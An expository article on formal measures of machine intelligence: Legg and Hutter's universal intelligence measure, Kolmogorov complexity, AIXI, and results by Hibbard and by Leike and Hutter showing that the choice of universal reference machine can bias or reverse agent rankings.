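# Formal Measures of Machine Intelligence and the Choice of Test Environments

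## How a formal measure of machine intelligence is built

A formal measure of machine intelligence is a mathematical rule that assigns a score to any agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot or a person at a keyboard. The best-known rule comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). It scores an agent by its average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the score to place human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuous scale, though it describes this use as not literal.

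Ordinary intelligence tests are unsuitable for machines. An IQ score ranks a person within a population, and there is no settled population of machines to compare against. IQ tests also rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of special-purpose programs written to answer IQ questions. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale, so they started with psychologists' definitions of intelligence. They found that ten definitions, by Alfred Binet, David Wechsler and others, involved an individual dealing with surroundings it does not fully know in advance, and some notion of success in doing so. They combined these ideas in their working definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

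Most of that phrase is fairly easy to express mathematically, but "a wide range" is harder because someone has to decide which environments to include and how much weight to give each one.

### Agents, environments and histories

In the formal version the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent answers with an action, and the cycle repeats. With o, r and a standing for these signals, the history (the record of everything so far) looks like this:

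o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …

The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given any history. The environment, μ, does the same for each possible next observation and reward. Both may depend on the whole history, not just the last exchange. Legg and Hutter put no limit on what generates the agent's actions, which could be a program, a function that no program can compute, or a human pushing buttons.

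A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write this probability as the product of the policy's probabilities for all the actions in the history and the environment's probabilities for all the observations and rewards. Any expected reward is an average over histories, weighted by these probabilities.

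Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal only through rewards, just as animal researchers reward a rat for the behaviour they want because they cannot explain the task in words. This is also the standard set-up in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. In a narrow sense, every agent then has the same goal, to collect reward. What it must do to earn that reward depends on the environment, so specifying an environment is enough to specify a test.

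"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" gives the Two Coins Game as an example. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, a guess of 1 is right half the time and a guess of 0 or 2 a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, 2 becomes the better guess. An agent that keeps count of the heads will learn this and switch to 2, while an agent with a fixed rule will keep guessing 1.

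### From rewards to a single value

Agents can differ in when they collect rewards. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36. The second agent catches up at cycle 640 and is ahead from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get relative to earlier ones.

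The usual device is discounting. Pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward in cycle i by γ to the power i. The value of policy π in environment μ is then

V(π, μ) = (1/Γ) × E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], with Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

where E stands for the expected value and division by Γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, "always guess 1" has value 0.5 and "always guess 2" has value 0.25, whatever γ is. In other environments γ matters a great deal. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts for about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps away counts for just over 0.004.

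Legg and Hutter were unhappy with this for a universal measure. An agent with γ = 0.95 has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and for every such horizon some task needs a longer one: five moves are enough for noughts and crosses and too few for chess. A discount of 1/i² would do better, because it makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. In the end they chose something simpler. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and define value as the plain expected sum:

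V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The Two Coins Game fails this condition because it keeps paying a dollar forever. A version with prizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would satisfy it, and "always guess 1" would again be worth 0.5. The condition moves the preference for early reward from the formula into the environments, which leaves a smaller class of environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) returned to discounting in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* and allowed any discount sequence with a finite sum. Under both approaches, value lies between 0 and 1.

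### Which environments, and why they cannot count equally

Legg and Hutter use only computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. There are uncountably many probability rules of the right form, and most have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests. They would also be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can calculate that a fair coin has probability one half of landing heads on each toss, even though no program can predict the actual outcomes.

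The restriction excludes nothing real if a computer could in principle simulate every physical process. Genewein and colleagues call that conjecture widely accepted but disputed, and mention Roger Penrose's suggestion that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce.

Because infinitely many environments remain, the measure cannot be a plain average. If every environment had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if every weight were zero, they would add up to zero. Some environments must therefore count for more than others. When weights add up to at most 1, no more than a hundred environments can have a weight of 0.01 or above, and no more than a million can have a weight of one millionth or above. Any environment distribution (the set of weights that determines how much each environment counts) therefore gives most of the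 influence to a finite group. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to justify giving the large weights to simple environments.

### Complexity as program length

Favouring simple environments requires a numerical measure of simplicity. Legg and Hutter take theirs from algorithmic information theory, which defines an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The programs run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory on a tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine when given a suitable program. Many universal machines exist, much as many programming languages do. Whoever defines the measure has to pick one, which is called the reference machine.

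The machine also has to be a prefix machine. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes such a machine as one that reads its input from left to right without backing up, and whose program is whatever input it has read by the time it halts. No complete program can be the beginning of a longer one, because the machine would already have stopped. This guarantees that if each program of n bits has weight 2^(−n), the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

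Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a small example with the four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. None begins another, and their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the sum of 2^(−length) is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The general proof treats each string as the first digits of a binary fraction. The string 10 corresponds to all numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start 0.10, which form an interval of length 1/4, and a string of n bits corresponds to an interval of length 2^(−n). Two of these intervals can overlap only if one string begins the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set never overlap. Since they all lie between 0 and 1, their lengths add up to at most 1. Without the prefix condition, the sum can grow without limit, because the two one-bit strings contribute 1, the four two-bit strings contribute another 1, and so do the strings of each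 greater length.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine and p ranges over its programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. For environments, Legg and Hutter number the whole class in a list and define K(μ) as the complexity of μ's number in the list. Leike and Hutter use a somewhat wider class, in which a program need only approach the probabilities from below and an environment may stop responding.

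How much does the choice of U matter to K? By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every x

Because U′ is universal, some program q makes it imitate U. Putting q in front of the shortest U-program for x gives a U′-program for x that is length(q) bits longer. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the larger of the two added lengths. The length of such a translating program is called the compiler length. Hutter traces the theorem to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s and notes that many people regard it as the birth of the field. The constant does not depend on x, but the theorem sets no upper limit on it. A difference of c bits in complexity changes the weight by a factor of 2^c, which is about a million for 20 bits.

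### The measure, and a small sum

All the parts are now in place. The universal intelligence of a policy π, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

with the sum running over every environment μ in the class. V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in one environment, the goal being whatever that environment rewards. The sum over μ stands for the "wide range". The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. Kraft's inequality keeps the total weight at or below 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1. No agent reaches either end. As Leike and Hutter observe, the class contains a "heaven" that pays full reward whatever the agent does and a "hell" that never pays anything.

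A toy version with only two environments shows the arithmetic.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Value of agent A | Value of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Υ(A) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.425

Υ(B) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.3625

Agent A scores higher, although B has the higher plain average, 0.7 against 0.5. A's lead of 0.3 in the simple environment adds 0.15 to its score after weighting, while B's lead of 0.7 in the complex one adds only 0.0875. If the complex environment needed just one bit fewer, two instead of three, the ranking would reverse, with B scoring 0.475 and A 0.45.

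Legg and Hutter check whether the measure ranks some less artificial agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, has a very high value in the chess environment and low values nearly everywhere else. Chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is tiny and Deep Blue scores very low. A crude learner keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit regularities in many environments.

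That learner cannot master an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because it does not connect its present action with its last one. A learner with a longer memory can master it. Looking ahead is a further improvement. In a playground environment, resting at the foot of a slide in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4), while climbing earns nothing at once and 2^(−k−1) on the way down in the following cycle. Over two cycles, climbing earns more than five times as much as resting, but a learner that looks only at the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

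The resulting order (Deep Blue, table learner, longer memory, looking ahead) matches the one most people would give. But Legg and Hutter argue for it informally, without calculating a score for any of these agents, and they concede that for more complicated agents it is usually hard to establish which of two scores higher.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

Most of the theory instead reads the sum as the agent's expected reward in a single environment, the universal mixture, usually written ξ. In this mixture, a lottery draws one of the original environments at the start, each with probability equal to its weight. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the leftover probability is a draw that gives no reward.) The agent is not told which environment was drawn, so from its side the whole setup is one environment. Its expected reward there is the weighted average of its values in the separate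 environments, which is Υ. Leike and Hutter adopt this equation, Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), as part of their definition.

The weights in the mixture can be defined in two ways. The formula above weights each environment by its shortest program alone. The alternative is to add up 2^(−length) over all the programs that produce the environment. An environment with exactly three programs, of 3, 5 and 5 bits, would have weight 0.125 if only the shortest counts and 0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.03125 = 0.1875 if all three count. Real environments have infinitely many programs, since anyone can pad a program with useless instructions, but the shortest one always supplies the largest term, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out for the corresponding sum over strings. Leike and Hutter describe the two mixtures as equivalent but not necessarily equal, meaning that they agree up to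 a constant factor. Summing over all programs is more convenient for sampling, because fair coin tosses fed to the reference machine produce each program with probability 2^(−length).

If Υ is the value earned in ξ, then the highest-scoring agent is the one that acts optimally in ξ. Hutter defined this agent in 2000 and named it AIXI. Its initial beliefs about which environment it is in are the weights of the universal mixture. After each observation and reward, it shifts belief towards the environments that made them more probable. At every step, it takes the action with the highest expected future reward under its current beliefs, assuming it will choose later actions the same way.

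AIXI is optimal on a weighted average across environments, but it is not the best agent in every environment, as Genewein and colleagues stress. In the toy example, an agent with value 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complex one would score 0.5125. But if the two environments look the same at first and reward opposite first moves, no agent can do well in both. The best an agent can do is make the move with the higher weighted return, which will often be the one that suits the simple environment.

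Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's top score on Υ is not an independent discovery about intelligence. The same link holds for other classes of environments and other weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) equates maximal intelligence on such a measure with optimal play in the corresponding mixture of environments. The top-scoring agent therefore depends on the choice of weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

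Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition rather than a usable test because no program can compute K. Longer searches can lower an estimate of K towards its true value, but no general procedure can confirm that the estimate has reached it, so a practical test has to use a substitute for K.

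## How the choice of universal machine can fix the score

Someone who could compute K exactly would still have to specify the reference machine. That choice is supposed to be a convention, like the choice of programming language for a calculation, so it should not decide which agent scores higher. If it does, the measure is biased. An IQ test printed only in French is biased in the same way, because much of the difference in scores comes from the language rather than from reasoning.

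### What Legg and Hutter conceded

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the short paper that preceded their 2007 article, dealt with the choice of machine in one sentence. They reasoned that K is independent of the machine up to an additive constant, so "we simply pick one". They listed "unbiased" among the measure's virtues because it favours simple environments whatever those environments are about, but they listed the choice of machine among its weaknesses. Changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, and they warned that the change could be significant for agents less complex than the machine.

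In the 2007 article, Legg and Hutter moved this admission to the entry headed "Unbiased". There they compare their measure with human tests, which may emphasize logic puzzles or language depending on the test writer's culture and theories. They wanted to avoid this bias by basing the weights on computation. All the models of computation proposed so far have turned out equally powerful, which suggests that computation is not the product of a particular culture. But two machines that can compute the same things may need programs of very different lengths, and the weights depend on length. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they "have not entirely removed the problem" and that relative rankings can change with the machine.

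They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents. They were also no longer very worried about simple agents such as the table learner, and wrote that the order of those agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. They suggested limiting the number of states and symbols the machine may have, and noted that attempts to identify a uniquely simplest machine had not yet produced an elegant solution. These were only expectations, since they did not calculate any agent's score on two different machines.

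### A machine built around one environment

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out how bad the choice could be. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, answers the 2006 paper with a short proof. His Proposition 1 says that for any environment μ in the class and any number ε above zero, however small, there is a prefix universal machine U_μ on which every agent π satisfies

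V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

An agent's score over all computable environments is half its value in the environment μ, plus a negligible amount. Whoever chooses the universal machine can choose any of these environments as μ, and the same machine gives this result for every agent.

To build U_μ, start with an ordinary universal machine U₀ and choose a whole number n large enough that 2^(−n) is below ε. The new machine looks first at how many zeros its program starts with. With n = 9 it behaves like this:

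| Start of the program | What U_μ does | Share of the total weight available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes μ | 0.5 |
| One to nine 0s, then a 1 | Runs forever and produces nothing | About 0.499 |
| Ten 0s | Runs the rest of the program as U₀ would | About 0.001 |

This is a valid reference machine. No complete program is the beginning of another, because "1" is the only program that starts with a 1, and every other program is ten zeros followed by a program for U₀, which is itself a prefix machine. The machine is universal because it can run any U₀-program with ten zeros in front.

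The shortest program for μ is now the single digit 1, so K(μ) = 1 and μ has weight 1/2. Every other environment needs ten zeros followed by a program for U₀. Its complexity is therefore exactly ten bits higher than it was on U₀, and its weight is 1/1,024 of what it was. By Kraft's inequality the old weights added up to at most 1, so the new weights of all environments other than μ add up to at most 2^(−10), or about 0.00098. Values lie between 0 and 1, so together these environments can add no more than 0.00098 to anyone's score, and they cannot subtract anything. That proves both halves of the proposition. (Hibbard uses the looser bound 2^(−n), which is all the proof needs.)

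The programs that run forever take up weight that could otherwise go to environments other than μ. If U_μ switched to U₀ after a single zero, those environments could share up to half the total. Hibbard mentions that the programs that run forever could compute μ instead. This would not change Υ as Legg and Hutter define it, because only the shortest program for each environment counts. But under the alternative weighting, which adds up the weights of all the programs for an environment, μ would have at least 0.999 of the total weight, and an agent's score would be almost exactly its value in μ.

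On U_μ, an agent that is perfect in μ and earns nothing in any other environment scores 0.5. An agent that earns nothing in μ and is perfect everywhere else scores less than 0.001. No real agent fits either description, because some environments reward every agent and others reward none. But 0.5 is still the minimum score for any agent that is perfect in μ, and any agent that earns nothing in μ still scores below 0.001. With n = 19 instead of 9, the second agent would score below one millionth.

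In Legg and Hutter's own example, Deep Blue ranks below the crude table learner because chess takes many bits to describe. Let μ be the chess environment, and suppose that Deep Blue has value 0.9 there and the table learner 0.05. Using U_μ reverses this sensible ranking, giving Deep Blue a score of at least 0.45 and the table learner less than 0.026, even though the agents and the class of environments are unchanged.

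On U_μ, all environments except μ lose the same factor of 1,024 in weight, so their weights relative to one another are the same as on U₀. The original measure therefore still decides the order of two agents, but only when they have equal values in μ.

### AIXI on somebody else's machine

Hibbard points out that AIXI can score lower than another agent when the measure does not use AIXI's reference machine. AIXI is uncomputable, but its possible behaviour over the first n steps fits in a finite table, and a program can contain any finite table. Some computable environment therefore gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each of those steps and another agent a reward of 1. If those steps carry 90 per cent of the weight that the measure attaches to rewards over time, AIXI's value in this environment is at most 0.1 and the other agent's is at least 0.9. Building U_μ around this environment, again with ten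 zeros, gives the other agent a score of at least 0.45 and AIXI a score of less than 0.051.

This does not contradict the theorem that AIXI is optimal. A version of AIXI that used U_μ for its initial beliefs would have the top score on U_μ, but it would be a different agent with different first moves.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* takes the more hopeful view that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. About half of the samples drawn on U_μ would be the hostile environment, so a capable learner would have many chances to learn which actions are rewarded there. Hibbard's example relies on AIXI encountering that environment without such training. But Υ as defined in 2007 includes no training period and counts every reward from the first step, so the reply applies to a modified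 measure.

### Why the invariance theorem does not help

The invariance theorem does not rule all this out. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the score on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the universal machine, but then says that, by the theorem, another machine "would give the same result". U_μ shows where this reasoning fails.

Suppose μ has a complexity of 1,000 bits on U₀ and 1 bit on U_μ, while the complexity of every other environment differs by 10 bits between the two machines. The invariance theorem still holds, because it requires only that some constant bound all the differences, and 999 bits is enough. But switching from U₀ to U_μ multiplies the weight of μ by 2^999.

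Complexity appears in the exponent of the weights, so an additive constant of c bits in K becomes a factor of 2^c (1,024 for ten bits), as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes for the corresponding weights on strings. If the weights are also divided by their total so that they add up to exactly 1, that total may change too, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the combined change by a factor of 4^c (a little over a million for ten bits). The bound is part of a guarantee about predictors trained under one machine's weights and tested under another's. The guarantee keeps its form, but its constants may be large because they grow exponentially with compiler length.

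Legg and Hutter said that invariance "affords us some protection", and the amount can be calculated. If changing the universal machine changes no environment's complexity by more than c bits, it can't reduce any environment's weight, or any agent's score, by more than a factor of 2^c. With c = 10, an agent that scores 0.4 on one machine scores at least about 0.0004 on the other. The theorem guarantees that two agents keep their order only if the higher score is more than 4^c times the lower, because the higher score could fall by a factor of 2^c while the lower rises by the same factor. But the "heaven" environment gives every agent full reward, so no agent can score less than heaven's weight. If heaven has a complexity of 20 bits, no agent can score more than 2^20 (about a million) times as much as another. That limit equals 4^c when c = 10, so the theorem then protects no ranking.

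On the size of c for machines that people might actually use, *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's 1965 expectation that reasonable choices would give complexities differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Kolmogorov was thinking of long strings, and a difference of 200 bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But the same difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^60.

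The theorem is more useful where a constant can be ignored, as in the definition of a random infinite sequence, which *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains. A sequence is random if there is a fixed c such that, for every N, its first N digits have complexity at least N − c. Changing the machine changes the value of c but not whether one exists, so the same sequences are random for every universal machine.

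Prediction is another example, at least when the sequence is computable and involves no chance. A predictor with weights based on program length makes a number of errors bounded by the sequence's complexity. A different machine changes that bound by a constant, so *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that prediction in this sense works with any machine. The predictor's initial weights may be poor, but it corrects them as data arrive. An intelligence score has no such correction, because an agent's performance does not change the weights in Υ. Even for prediction, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that invariance is far from showing that two universal priors make the same predictions, and describes the choice of machine as a problem that many people regard as a main challenge for the theory.

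### One or two bits can be enough

A less contrived machine than U_μ can also change a ranking. Suppose a second machine swaps the two complexities in the earlier toy measure, so the environment that needed 3 bits now needs 1 and the other needs 3. The agents' values stay the same.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the first environment | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value in the second environment | 0.2 | 0.9 |
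| Score with complexities 1 and 3 | 0.425 | 0.3625 |
| Score with complexities 3 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.5125 |

A's score falls by more than half and B wins easily, even though no complexity has changed by more than two bits. The labels "simple" and "complex" have also been reversed, and there is no mathematical reason to treat either machine's classification as the correct one.

A milder change would be enough to put B ahead. A wins only while the first environment has more than 7/3 times the weight of the second, and shortening the description of the second, more complex environment by one bit cuts that ratio from 4 to 2.

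If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, no set of positive weights can give it the lower score. But two agents worth comparing will usually each beat the other in some environment, so Proposition 1 gives a machine for each that ranks it first. For example, if A's value in μ exceeds B's by 0.2, any ε up to 0.1 guarantees A the higher score on U_μ. Leike and Hutter later proved that much stronger reversals are possible.

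Such differences could arise without any intention to favour an agent, much as ordinary programming languages suit different tasks. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* gives the example of a reference machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists. Environments that can be described compactly in terms of lists would have more weight, so anyone trying to raise an agent's score would do best to focus on them. With a machine resembling Prolog, a language built around logical rules, they would focus on environments with a rule-like structure instead. The example doesn't establish whether the two machines would rank real agents differently, which depends on the particular agents and program lengths.

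### What the proposition proves

Hibbard concludes that the universal machine must be constrained in some way if the measure is not to be biased towards specific environments. The proof supports this, because a definition that allows any universal machine allows U_μ for every μ, and so allows almost any single test to pass for a measure of general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum, and an agent likewise has no position on it until the universal machine is fixed.

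The proof shows only that such a machine exists, by constructing one with μ wired into it. It does not show that two natural machines would disagree about anything. The technique was already familiar from work on strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) described a universal machine that works just like another one except that a very short program makes it run a chosen long program. For any string, however complex, some universal machine built this way can print it from a one-bit program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this result a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in specially designed, pathological cases, and regards a machine as natural if it contains no extreme biases.

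That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks U_μ is typical, but it doesn't give a way to recognise a natural machine. Saying that such a machine lacks extreme biases only describes the machine we want. The *Treatise* also expects natural machines to agree on complexity only to within a reasonably small constant, and in the toy example a change of just one bit reverses a ranking. Legg and Hutter's suggested limit on the machine's states and symbols would help against the chess version of U_μ, because a description of chess needs space in the machine. It would help less if μ were very simple, because wiring in a simple environment makes the machine only slightly larger.

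Another response is to accept that the score depends on the choice of machine and to take advantage of it. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) lists Hibbard among those who have called the measure subjective, and suggests that this sensitivity could be useful because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. This deliberately uses Hibbard's construction, and it makes sense as long as the choice is stated. But it gives up on a single scale for all agents, which was Legg and Hutter's reason for turning to computation.

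### Three versions of the argument

The version with the fullest proofs is subtitled "Extended Version" but dates from December 2008, before the published paper. Hibbard (2009) cut it to two pages under the same main title for AGI-09, the second conference on artificial general intelligence, whose proceedings appeared in June 2009. The short paper keeps Proposition 1 and its proof but cites the 2008 text for a further result, that every agent gets the same score under one even-handed weighting of finite environments. Hibbard also kept two points that reviewers had discouraged, about whether longer programs should count for more and about the finite size of the physical universe.

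The journal article, retitled *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009), repeats the claim that a constraint on universal machines is necessary. Its abstract omits the "less abstract measure" that the 2008 abstract presented as the next step. The article belongs to the journal's first issue, of December 2009, as dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 1* confirms, although the publisher's website dates it November 2011.

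Hibbard returned to the proposition in his 2014 book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that reference machines "pose subtle problems". By then he was willing to consider the kind of remedy Legg and Hutter had proposed, such as choosing the universal machine with the fewest states.

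## How far rankings can change with the universal machine

A very simple agent can beat AIXI in Hibbard's hostile environment. With two possible actions and a blank observation at every step, AIXI's first n losing moves form a fixed string of n bits. An agent that plays the opposite string earns full reward at each of those steps, so a list of n bits can rank above AIXI under a universal machine chosen to favor this environment.

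Leike and Hutter showed that much worse reversals are possible. Their proofs use the simple lemma that shrinking all the weights in a universal mixture ξ and giving the freed weight to any environment in the class produces another universal mixture. For example, 0.001ξ + 0.999ν is a universal mixture in which the environment ν has almost all the weight. This mixture can supply either AIXI's initial beliefs or the weights in Υ.

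Choosing weights directly in this way is closely related to choosing a machine. *Solomonoff induction* treats the two choices as equivalent for predictors if a program can compute the weights. Legg and Hutter's shortest-program weights are slightly more restrictive, because no environment can have a weight above one half.

### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's initial beliefs can make it follow any computable policy π, even "do nothing". To arrange this, Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ while the agent follows π. At the agent's first departure from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. They then give AIXI the beliefs

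ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can shift its belief from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, its belief in ν stays at about 99 per cent.

Following π is worth the same under ν and ξ. Departing from π is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its average value is at most 0.0099. At each step, AIXI therefore follows π whenever that is worth more than 0.01, and considers departing only when it has little to lose. Leike and Hutter call these beliefs the dogmatic prior because fear of "hell" makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

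The proof requires the universal mixture to belong to the class of environments, which is true of the class used there but not of Legg and Hutter's narrower one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement by pairing each environment with a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives no reward once the agent deviates from π.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, random guessing averages 1/2 per bit, but a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right and averages 1/3. In a row of slot machines, such a prior can keep AIXI forever at any machine that pays something. The effect depends on looking ahead, since Leike and Hutter note that a version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward does succeed at sequence prediction.

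In these cases, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, but AIXI never learns what other actions would bring. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, explains that the agent eventually decides its policy is good enough and that more exploration is not worthwhile.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to several agents. For any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent acts optimally given what it believes and never observes anything that contradicts it. These beliefs need not come from a universal prior. The paper also indicates that the problem is smaller in a repeated game where each player knows its own reward function and sees everyone's actions. For conventional agents, which treat themselves as separate from their environment, such stable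 patterns then match the play of some Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing policy alone. Dogmatic beliefs can support a much wider range of behavior when rewards are unknown, as they are throughout Legg and Hutter's framework.

### From bad beliefs to bad scores

Because rewards in the distant future count for very little, an AIXI that copies π for long enough earns almost exactly what π earns. For any positive margin, some dogmatic prior keeps the difference between their rewards below that margin in every environment. Leike and Hutter use this to lower AIXI's score towards the bottom of the scale.

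A reward minimiser, which plans as AIXI does but seeks as little reward as possible, gets the lowest possible score. Like AIXI, it is uncomputable, and a dogmatic prior can only enforce a computable policy. However, Leike and Hutter's Theorem 11 shows that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any policy's score. The proof constructs a policy that follows a lookup table of the other policy's first k actions and then acts arbitrarily. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after step 90 carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so a table for 90 steps gets within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even with only two possible percepts (combinations of observation and reward) at each step, that table would have about 10^27 entries, so the theorem doesn't show that such a policy could be built in practice.

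This gives the first reversal, Corollary 13. Some computable policy scores almost as badly as the reward minimiser, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it. This AIXI has the top score under its own weights but nearly the lowest possible score under the original ones.

Corollary 14 keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure. The new measure gives weight 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. All environments share the remaining ε in their old proportions. AIXI then scores at most ε, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. Hibbard's environment has to oppose AIXI for n steps, whereas in this one the first action determines every reward.

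With Legg and Hutter's shortest-program weights, Proposition 1 gives a slightly weaker result, in which AIXI scores less than ε and the others score at least 0.5. Adding near-copies of the environment can raise the 0.5 bound. If the programs 1, 01, 001 and so on each compute a version that shows different observations after the first action, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and with enough versions the total comes as close to 1 as desired.

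According to Corollary 15, any computable policy π can score within ε of the maximum on some version of Υ. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing. The dogmatic prior provides the weights that make this possible. An agent that departs from π receives no further reward in ν, so it can only beat π through the small weight left on ξ.

A score near the maximum need not be near 1. Apart from a rescaling of the weights, π keeps its earlier score, and the best score any agent can reach falls to about that level. Proposition 1 can give "do nothing" a score that is high in absolute terms, using an environment that gives full reward until the agent acts. "Do nothing" then scores at least 0.5, and an agent that acts at the first step scores almost 0.

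### A scale with a hole in it

These constructions also affect what a score means. Leike and Hutter describe a measure that gives a weight of 0.999 to one environment, where the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every deterministic policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action, so agents of very different ability get nearly the same score if their first actions lead to the same outcome.

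The gap exists only for deterministic policies, the only kind that *Bad Universal Priors* (2015) considers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* later allows policies to choose at random and shows that they can reach every score between the minimum and the maximum. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5 on the same measure, but this score results from the coin toss and doesn't indicate a middling level of ability.

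### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which doesn't depend on how much weight each environment gets. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter's Theorem 18 shows that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

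The proof assumes that some policy B beats A in this sense and then finds an environment where A does better. Since B earns more than A somewhere, there must be a first point at which they act differently after the same history. Call this step k. Now define an environment μ that works as follows:

1. Up to step k, it replays the observations and rewards of that shared history.
2. At step k, it checks the agent's action.
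3. If the action is A's, it pays 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise it pays 0 at every step from then on.

A and B earn the same before step k, and afterwards A earns all the reward and B earns none. B therefore does worse than A in μ, which contradicts the assumption. μ is computable even if A is not, because its program only has to contain a finite history and one action. μ also needs only finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments.

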